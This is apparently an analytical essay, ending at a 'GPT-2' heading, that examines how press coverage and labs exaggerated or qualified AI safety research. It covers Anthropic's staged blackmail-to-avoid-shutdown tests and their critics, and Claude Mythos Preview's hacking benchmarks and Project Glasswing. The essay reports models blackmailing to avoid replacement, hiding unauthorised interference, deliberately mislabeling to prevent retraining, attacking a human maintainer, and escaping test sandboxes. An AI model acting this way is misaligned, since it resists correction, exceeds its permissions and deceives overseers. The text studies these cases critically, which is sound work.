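The lethal scenario attracted the most alarming headlines. Fox 5 New York's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* mentioned "controlled experiments" in its first sentence. In October, more than three months after the post, the entertainment site LADbible returned to the story with *Shocking report finds AI willing to let humans die to avoid shutdown* (Burke, 2025), which described models ready to "take deliberate actions that lead to death". The quoted words are Anthropic's, but Anthropic's sentence continued "in this artificial setup".

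The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, lists the staged test in its database of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), has an AI-generated summary that attributes the threats to "research experiments". Someone who only skimmed the titles would probably assume that the incident had happened at a real company.

The articles usually mentioned that the events were staged, but their headlines usually left this out. No headline in this sample mentioned that the models had no other way to avoid replacement, or that the researchers had tuned the prompts to produce blackmail.

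The dramatic language started with Anthropic, which wrote that the behavior came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". VentureBeat then wrote that the systems "didn't just malfunction" but "deliberately chose harmful actions". In its conclusion, Anthropic also wrote that its research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously", which was less suited to a headline but better answered what most readers wanted to know.

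### What happens with health news

Researchers have studied this process much more thoroughly in medicine. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011. The study compared each release with the scientific paper it announced and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all.

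The researchers checked whether each press release or news story went beyond the paper by giving readers stronger advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying results from animals or cells to people.

| | Advice | Cause from correlation | Animals to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that exaggerated | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News that exaggerated when the release did | 58% | 81% | 86% |
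| News that exaggerated when the release did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Odds ratio | 6.5 | 20 | 56 |
| Exaggerated releases that got any coverage | 59% | 57% | 50% |
| Other releases that got any coverage | 52% | 50% | 43% |

News was about nine times as likely to exaggerate animal results when the press release had done so, about four and a half times as likely for claims about causes, and about three and a half times as likely for advice. The odds ratio of 56 for animal results is larger because it compares odds rather than probabilities. If 86% of stories exaggerate, the odds are about 6 to 1, and if 10% do, they are about 1 to 9. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second.

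The universities' exaggerated press releases got coverage slightly more often than the others, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Caveats may not put journalists off, despite what press officers might fear. Among releases about correlations, 69% of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, though few releases had a caveat.

The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may have independently made the same mistake about some papers. It also can't show how toned-down versions of the exaggerated releases would have done. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so much of the exaggeration probably came from the releases. Universities can also change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams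 and colleagues, 2020) found fewer overstatements about causes after the 2014 results came out.

News stories repeated "willing" and "deliberate" from Anthropic's post, much as newspapers repeat "causes" from university press releases. AI labs should expect their wording to spread this way. If Anthropic had put "when we left them no alternative" beside every blackmail rate, more reporters would probably have repeated that phrase too.

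The finding about coverage may not apply to AI labs. About half of the universities' releases got no coverage, whereas a famous lab can count on some attention for a new model. A threat to expose an affair also makes a better story than most health research. Whatever Anthropic's motives for publishing an alarming result, there is no reason to think a blander account would have received as much coverage.

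Sumner and colleagues also had a peer-reviewed paper to compare each press release with. Anthropic's post was both the scientific report and the publicity for it, so journalists had no separate, more sober version to consult. Anthropic published its code, which let outsiders repeat the experiment, but few reporters could do that before a deadline.

### "Lessons from a Chimp"

A month after the June post, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, criticized the science behind such demonstrations. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compares research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want an AI to have.

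A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words. They had no estimate of how often she would have produced an apt pair by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimp called Nim, but he recorded every session. The recordings showed that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging repeatedly for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funding for the field collapsed.

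Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies too much on similar anecdotes. In a well-known one, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

They also find that many studies lack a proper control condition. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would find this frightening. But if the conflict is between finishing a task and obeying a shutdown command, researchers may report the same wavering as resistance to human control. A good experiment would test whether the menacing story changes the model's behavior.

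Summerfield and colleagues' other main complaint is about words that attribute beliefs and desires to a model, such as Anthropic's description of models "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions" in the blackmail study. They compare a model to an actor, whose readiness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. They also object that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal, so it can't show how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

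This criticism fits some parts of the blackmail study better than others. The study was more than an anecdote, since it included 100 runs per model and a control version. The version without a goal also helps to test whether the models were just following instructions. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to 0% without the goal, so its instructions probably explain most of its behavior. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed 86% of the time, which is hard to explain as obedience, though it could still have been playing a part in what looked like a thriller.

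### The case for staged tests

Defenders of such tests argue that their purpose is to find a danger before it causes harm. Anthropic described its experiments as a search for early warnings. Peter Salib, writing in the law and national security publication Lawfare, saw the results as support for a long-standing prediction that as AI systems get better at pursuing goals, they will by default use whatever strategies might succeed, including criminal ones. That argument depends less on how often blackmail happens today than on the fact that it appeared without anyone asking for it.

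Summerfield and colleagues anticipated several such replies. One is that an anecdote is enough to reveal a worst case. They answer that researchers must still show that the behavior is repeatable, since a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be a cheat or may have made a mistake. They concede that their chimpanzee analogy fails in one respect, because AI models are improving every few months, while the chimpanzees weren't getting rapidly better at language. They also accept that it is sometimes right to publish quickly and add controls later. But they argue that high stakes don't justify accepting weaker evidence, which could damage the credibility of the whole field.

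They are less convincing on whether it matters that a model is merely capable of scheming. They answer that a fully compliant model is less worrying because "you can tell them what to do". Anthropic had tried telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, and the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, a large improvement but still far from full compliance.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what models can do with what they are likely to do. Anthropic showed that many leading models could produce blackmail under pressure without being instructed to, and a staged test is a good way to show that. It did not show that they were likely to do so in an office, and it said so. A headline like "AI system resorts to blackmail" makes that likelihood sound established.

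### What happened outside the original scene

Outsiders have since used Anthropic's code to test more models. In one set of runs, permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of a small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%. The behavior therefore occurs outside Anthropic's own runs, and it depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers offered an explanation for this behavior in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of an AI using tools such as email. In their account, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might. In a related test about sabotage, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

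This gives a good deal of support to Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor. But the comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because a model playing a villain will still send the email if it is connected to a real email account.

Training reduced the problem, but the most obvious approach helped only modestly. When the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations, misbehavior on three staged tests fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included good ethical reasoning. A far smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own dilemmas worked just as well.

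Anthropic's shorter post on this work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Kutasov and colleagues add that a score of 0% on these tests doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

The press simplified this research too. In a GB News story published four days later, *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, Siddell (2026) blamed "reading too much science fiction". Kutasov and colleagues thought Claude had probably picked up its ideas of how AIs behave from science fiction, but they gave the gap in safety training as the main cause. The "human user" in the headline, Kyle, was fictional.

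Models may also behave well in a test because they recognize that it is a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test. The original 0% was therefore partly due to the model recognizing the test, although 7% is still far below Opus 4's 96%.

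Lynch and colleagues, one of whom works at the UK AI Security Institute, also built new scenarios for newer models. In one, a research agent objected to an experiment it was supposed to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Among the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, and it did so once. The researchers warn that they were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario against particular models, so these rates can't be used to rank the companies.

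Another of their experiments included the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. Claude models had to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the stated consequence was reversed, its error rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

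There has also been at least one real incident. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into changing his mind. He was a real person, unlike Kyle, and nobody had staged the dispute as a test. But this is a single case, like Washoe's "water bird", so it can't show how often agents behave this way.

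## Claude Mythos Preview, the model described as too dangerous to release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. The claim about its hacking ability was probably the most closely checked claim any lab made in 2026. Government testers, competing security firms, the makers of the Firefox browser and volunteers who maintain free software all produced evidence on it.

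### What Anthropic announced

Breaking into a computer usually requires a flaw in its software (a vulnerability) and a working way to use that flaw (an exploit). Finding flaws and building exploits take different skills, and Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser" if a user told it to. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

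The researchers disclosed how much searching this took. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but they warned that this price "only makes sense with full hindsight". Finding that flaw and several dozen lesser ones took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000 in total. OpenAI did not give a comparable total when it priced its mathematical results in August.

Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, including Microsoft and Apple. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. The plan was for them to fix their software before models with similar capabilities became common.

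The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from other people's accounts of the decision. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who later became one of the model's best-known skeptics, wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had "decided it was too dangerous to release to the public". Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* that the increase in capabilities "has led us to decide not to make it generally available". It added in a footnote that its formal safety policy did not require this, and it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had safeguards to control the most dangerous capabilities.

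According to the same system card, Anthropic staff claimed several times in the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind.

### The 72% success rate on Firefox

The most striking number in the announcement came from a test of exploit building. Anthropic took crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147 and sorted them into 50 categories. Each model had five attempts per category, or 250 in all, to turn a crash into an exploit that ran the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times (72.4%), while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

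The test was easier than attacking a real browser. The models worked on the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the sandbox and other defenses that an attacker would have to get past. They also didn't have to find the flaws, because Opus 4.6 had already found them.

About 50 pages into the system card, Anthropic also disclosed that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic therefore ran the test again without those bugs and put the results in charts. hugobowne transcribed the percentages in *Firefox 147*.

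| Model | Full success, all bugs | Full success, two bugs removed | Full or partial success, all bugs | Full or partial success, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | About 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

The 72.4% measures how reliably Mythos Preview could look through a pile of crashes, pick out one of the two easiest bugs and exploit it. It can be mistaken for the share of Firefox's flaws that the model could exploit. In the two tests together, the model exploited four distinct bugs. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the two easiest, but that matters little because it had fixed all the others in the test too.

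That is still a worrying skill, since an attacker needs only one bug that works. But the lead over earlier models depends heavily on whether the test includes the two easy bugs. With all the bugs included, Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often as Opus 4.6. Without the two easy ones, it succeeded between five and six times as often as Sonnet 4.6, the best older model on that test. If that test also had 250 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded 11 times and Sonnet 4.6 twice, which is too few successes to measure the lead precisely.

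Schneier's April article overstated Anthropic's result, saying that Mythos had turned flaws "it found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks". An older model had found the flaws, the 181 successes were mostly repeats of the same two attacks, and none would have worked on a complete copy of Firefox without further exploits. Anthropic's technical post had called the successes "JavaScript shell exploits", which was accurate but meant little to anyone outside the field.

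### Other tests of exploit building

Anthropic designed and ran the Firefox test itself. The best outside evidence on the same skill is in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

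Two of the newer benchmarks contributed a lot to that lead. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine used by Google's Chrome, and gives a model credit for each step it completes towards running its own code. Mythos Preview completed every step on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two, though Mythos Preview cost far more to run. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in browsers, Linux and other programs. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Anthropic called both academic benchmarks and said it had supported their development. Anthropic's support doesn't make the scores wrong, but it does make them less independent than they look.

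XBOW, a security company that Anthropic had given access to the model, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own benchmark for attacking websites. XBOW keeps the benchmark private, and Epoch AI could not confirm details of how it works. XBOW also thought that GPT-5.5, which is much cheaper, was probably the better choice for most jobs.

Anthropic's claim about exploit building holds up across several tests by different groups. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic had worried most about this skill, especially the model's ability to combine small footholds into a complete attack.

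### "Thousands" of serious flaws

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had "identified thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". They couldn't describe most of these, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They admitted that they couldn't be certain the flaws were that serious. Human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic reached its figure of thousands by assuming that the unchecked reports would hold up at a similar rate.

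Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* put "just 198 manual reviews" in its headline. The real problem was how Anthropic chose the reports rather than how many it chose. It sent its most severe findings to the reviewers first, and those may have been unusually clear cases. If it had picked 198 reports at random, the true rate of agreement would very likely be within about four or five percentage points of 89%.

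The model rated 6,202 flaws in free software as high or critical in severity. By May 22, outside firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and judged that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved either rating. If that second rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be high or critical. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners reported more than ten thousand other flaws in their own software, which outsiders mostly can't check.

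The software's maintainers agreed less with the severity ratings than the outside firms did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported on 27 findings with public identifiers, eight of which Mythos had rated critical. Only one of the eight kept that rating. In one case, Mythos was right about the code but wrong about the conditions for exploiting it. The maintainers of Temporal Server gave that flaw a severity score of 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it.

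Maintainers may be tempted to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best how people use it. If their stricter ratings applied to all 6,202 findings and one in ten wasn't real, about 3,000 serious flaws would remain. This estimate is rough because the rated findings weren't chosen at random, but it suggests that "thousands" was right. In April, the evidence supported something closer to "probably thousands", which is also what Anthropic's next paragraph amounted to. The unqualified sentence was therefore a mild overclaim, though later evidence mostly supported it.

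Anthropic also posted hashes of its reports on many unpublished flaws. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer derives from a document. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was posted. Semgrep's *Mythos* cited these hashes in reply to people who accused Anthropic of making up vulnerabilities. But a hash proves only that a report existed when Anthropic posted the hash, so somebody still has to check whether the report is correct.

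### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out a whole cyberattack, and described the first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One part of the evaluation used "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

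The other part was more realistic. AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimated this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

This network had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, but AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

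These first results came from an earlier version of the model than the one Glasswing partners received. A newer version that AISI tested in May finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

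The two versions also explain much of an argument about GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released that model publicly, nothing terrible had followed, and it did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 often did match the early version of Mythos Preview. The April version was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5, but this was hard to see on some older benchmarks because both models were already close to the maximum score.

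AISI's results support Anthropic's account of the model as a capable attacker, within the limits that AISI stated. They provide no evidence about whether the model could successfully attack a bank or power company with a competent security team.

### Whether cheaper models could find the same flaws

The most popular objection to Anthropic's story came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported giving small, cheap models two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, the old one in OpenBSD and another in a related system, FreeBSD. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model worked it out fully, and another got most of it.

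The models had a great deal of help. Fort had extracted the faulty function from a large operating system and explained its purpose. The question about OpenBSD also included a hint about the kind of arithmetic error involved. Fort said the experiments didn't show that small models could find and exploit such flaws without help.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a more damaging result. Chase Brower, a user of X, had shown one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions. Every model found the flaw in the faulty code each time, but only one consistently recognized the repaired code as safe. Three called the repaired code vulnerable every time, including the model that cost $0.11. A model that calls all code vulnerable will also flag all faulty code, so the perfect score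 on the faulty code is weak evidence that these models would be useful for finding flaws.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tried the test without the hints in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked each model eight times to find the vulnerability. It concluded that none of them found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints".

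Semgrep's own tables show slightly better results for the models. GPT-5.4 identified the right FreeBSD function and an important part of the mechanism in two of its eight whole-file attempts. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both did so all eight times. Supplying the function gave the models a large hint, but they still had to work out what the flaw was.

Eight attempts are also few for this kind of search. A model that finds a flaw 10% of the time will miss it eight times in a row about 43% of the time. Anthropic made around a thousand runs on OpenBSD, spread over many files, and didn't publish how many examined the file with the flaw. Without that number, nobody can say how much better Mythos Preview was than the models that failed.

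Another company, Vidoc Security, then got a different result with two of the same models. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a system that divides code into chunks and has a model review them. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw this way in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. On another of Anthropic's examples, both models found the right part of the code but misunderstood the flaw. Vidoc's title overstates its results, but the experiment shows that an older public model could sometimes find one of the hardest flaws with a good system built around it.

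Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* later compared models on a single type of website flaw, one that lets users see other people's records. Mythos came 15th out of 17 in the share of known flaws it found. Semgrep warned that it had scored Mythos differently from the others and had run it inside a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Even so, a model far ahead at finding every sort of vulnerability would be unlikely to come 15th.

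### What it found in curl and Firefox

Maintainers' own experience is in some ways better evidence than these replications, because they were looking for flaws that nobody knew about. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool used on an enormous number of devices. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it, and Stenberg's team confirmed one, of low severity. Of the other four, Garrity counts three as false alarms and one as an ordinary bug, while Epoch AI counts all four as false alarms. Stenberg saw "no evidence" that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

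Mythos Preview found little in curl and missed some real flaws. AISLE, a rival, then scanned the repaired version and found six more that received official identifiers, so its system did better, at least on this program. Mythos Preview may still have had few flaws to find, because curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world and several AI tools had already checked it.

In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that it had found using Mythos Preview. In 2025, it typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. More than 100 people contributed code to the whole effort, which suggests that the problems were real.

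Mozilla explained that it rates a bug high when the bug causes certain kinds of crash that an attacker might be able to use, usually without testing whether one could. In most cases, one such bug isn't enough to take over Firefox. The engineers also saw the model repeatedly try and fail to escape the browser's sandbox by a route Mozilla had already closed.

Anthropic pointed out in May that 271 vulnerabilities was more than ten times what Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6. The comparison makes the new model look better than the evidence justifies. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities over two weeks in the earlier work. Mozilla then built its own system for running models on many parts of Firefox at once, checking their findings and discarding duplicates. It first used Opus 4.6 in that system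 and was already impressed by the results. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques for the improvement, and nobody has published a comparison of the two models using the same system and budget.

The 271 may also understate what the final model could have done, because Mozilla had used "an early version" of Mythos Preview, according to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer (quoted in Willison, 2026).

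Epoch AI weighed evidence like this in June and thought it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws for a given amount of money. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organizations had risen to 262% above the 2025 average in May, but Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on finding them. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. Maintainers later overruled some of the severity ratings, which casts doubt on the model's advantage in judging severity.

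Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but it had much weaker evidence that the model was far better than others. XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better when it could read a program's source code, though the curl result and the success of older models inside good systems suggest a smaller advantage.

### How the skeptics' claims spread

The skeptics' results lost their caveats when others repeated them, much as labs' results do. Fort wrote that small models recovered "much of the same analysis" once somebody had isolated the code. The Decoder's headline described a crumbling myth, although the article said the studies did not dispute the model's overall performance. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* went further and said AISLE's research "demolishes that argument entirely", referring to the claim that only the most expensive models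 posed this problem. Tunguz wrote in *The Jagged Frontier of AI Security*, "Every single model found the overflow. Eight for eight", but the passage didn't mention that Fort had given the models the faulty function.

Tom's Hardware made mistakes that it could have avoided by checking Anthropic's post. It said Anthropic had tested the model on more than 7,000 pieces of software, when the figure referred to about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand projects. It also said the model had failed to exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux, but Carlini and colleagues reported several working Linux exploits.

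In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the press had "uncritically parroted" Anthropic. The complaint was fair, and Schneier's own article about 181 usable attacks was an example of such coverage. Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence at the time was mixed, so this flat denial overstated it as much as Anthropic's boldest sentences had.

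Several of those casting doubt on Anthropic had something to sell. AISLE concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, and its competing service is such a system. Schneier, who cites AISLE's research, reportedly advises the company. Semgrep found that models did better when conventional software first narrowed down where to look, and it makes such software. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells data about vulnerabilities. The figures in Help Net Security's report came from Echo, which sells software security.

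None of this shows they were wrong. Fort published the full transcripts and added the embarrassing result about repaired code to the same article. Semgrep's test mostly undercut AISLE's test, though both companies could have gained by making Mythos Preview look ordinary. Anthropic had much more money at stake than any of them, and its partners had reasons to stay on good terms with it. A commercial interest is a good reason to check how someone set up a test, and in this dispute the set-up usually explains the result.

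### The attack on HAWK

On July 28, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a weakness in HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures. Computers use these signatures to confirm, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

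The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for instance, would cut that work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, making it about 18 billion billion times easier. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no one's security was at risk.

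HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The withdrawal is unusually good confirmation, since they understood the method better than anyone and had strong reason to defend it. The model can't have been repeating an answer from its training data, because nobody had published one.

The HAWK result makes it much harder to argue that the model's abilities were mostly publicity. It has less bearing on the specific claims from April, because those were about flaws in how programmers had written software, while HAWK's weakness was in the mathematics. One success with an expert involved also can't show how often such attempts work.

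### How many flaws Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic expanded the program by about 150 organizations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It was also scanning free software itself and reporting flaws to the maintainers. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) counts how many findings reach each stage. The May figures below are from Help Net Security.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
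|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The November column includes flaws that other Claude models found, so it can't be used to judge Mythos Preview alone. In both months, outside reviewers had not examined most of the possible flaws.

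By November, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Schneier had said in June that there was "something fishy" about how few had been fixed. Anthropic had explained in May that maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that many were overwhelmed. Some had asked the company to slow down. The point about 90 days was reasonable in May but much weaker by November, although many of the reports were still recent. The overload seems real, since volunteers still had to spend time repairing flaws that had become easy to find.

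Some critics then made the number of fixes look even smaller. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had marked just 217 flaws as fixed in its ledger, the public list that accompanies the dashboard. Two days later, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the project had "resulted in only 217 vulnerabilities getting fixed". That total was too low, because Mozilla alone had fixed 271 in a single release of Firefox. The ledger covers what Anthropic reports to maintainers and leaves out what partners find and fix themselves.

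Anthropic is partly responsible for this confusion. Its dashboard showed 629 and its ledger showed 217, and Garrity had already noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the two figures were 421 and 202. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and questioned how a program with so many could report that 94.2% of its findings were valid. The rate is high partly because Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if someone else has already reported it. That's a defensible way to measure whether the model is hallucinating, but it overstates the program's contribution.

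Counting official identifiers, known as CVEs, is no more reliable. In April, VulnCheck found only one CVE that explicitly credited Glasswing, and by November it could attribute 442 to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. But one CVE can cover many bugs. Mozilla repaired 316 bugs from Firefox 150, most of them found with Mythos Preview, and grouped them under three CVEs.

Glasswing has made some important software safer, though it has fixed far fewer flaws than it has found. Anthropic acknowledged this in May, when it wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify and repair flaws. A reader who remembers only the "more than ten thousand" figure will think the program has gone much better than its own dashboard shows.

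### Whether it was too dangerous to release

On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview, though the same post said it looked forward to a general release "in the near future". Less than three weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5's less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, did modestly better than Mythos Preview on security tests. Either the safeguards improved very quickly or the May statement was more pessimistic than the company's actual view.

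Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without filters in April. The uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 is some reassurance, but that model was worse at building exploits, the skill Anthropic feared most. VulnCheck knew of only two Anthropic-credited flaws that attackers had used by November. That is also weak evidence, because Anthropic was reporting the flaws it found to the people who could fix them.

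Other evidence of danger has emerged since. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Anthropic didn't name the models in the notice, which is listed on its *Security* page. Epoch AI concluded that if capabilities like these became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

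The restriction looks like a sensible precaution, whether or not it also helped sales, but the evidence doesn't establish that the model was too dangerous to release in any form. By November, Anthropic was selling a stronger successor, Fable 5.2, to anyone who wanted it. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, its filters blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests than the previous version's, and Anthropic said they were just as strong.

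## Whether the labs' warnings are marketing

In 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2 on safety grounds and was accused of using the danger as a sales pitch. Anthropic later faced the same accusation when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. The accusation became a national argument in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of several labs called for slower AI development while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

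### GPT-2

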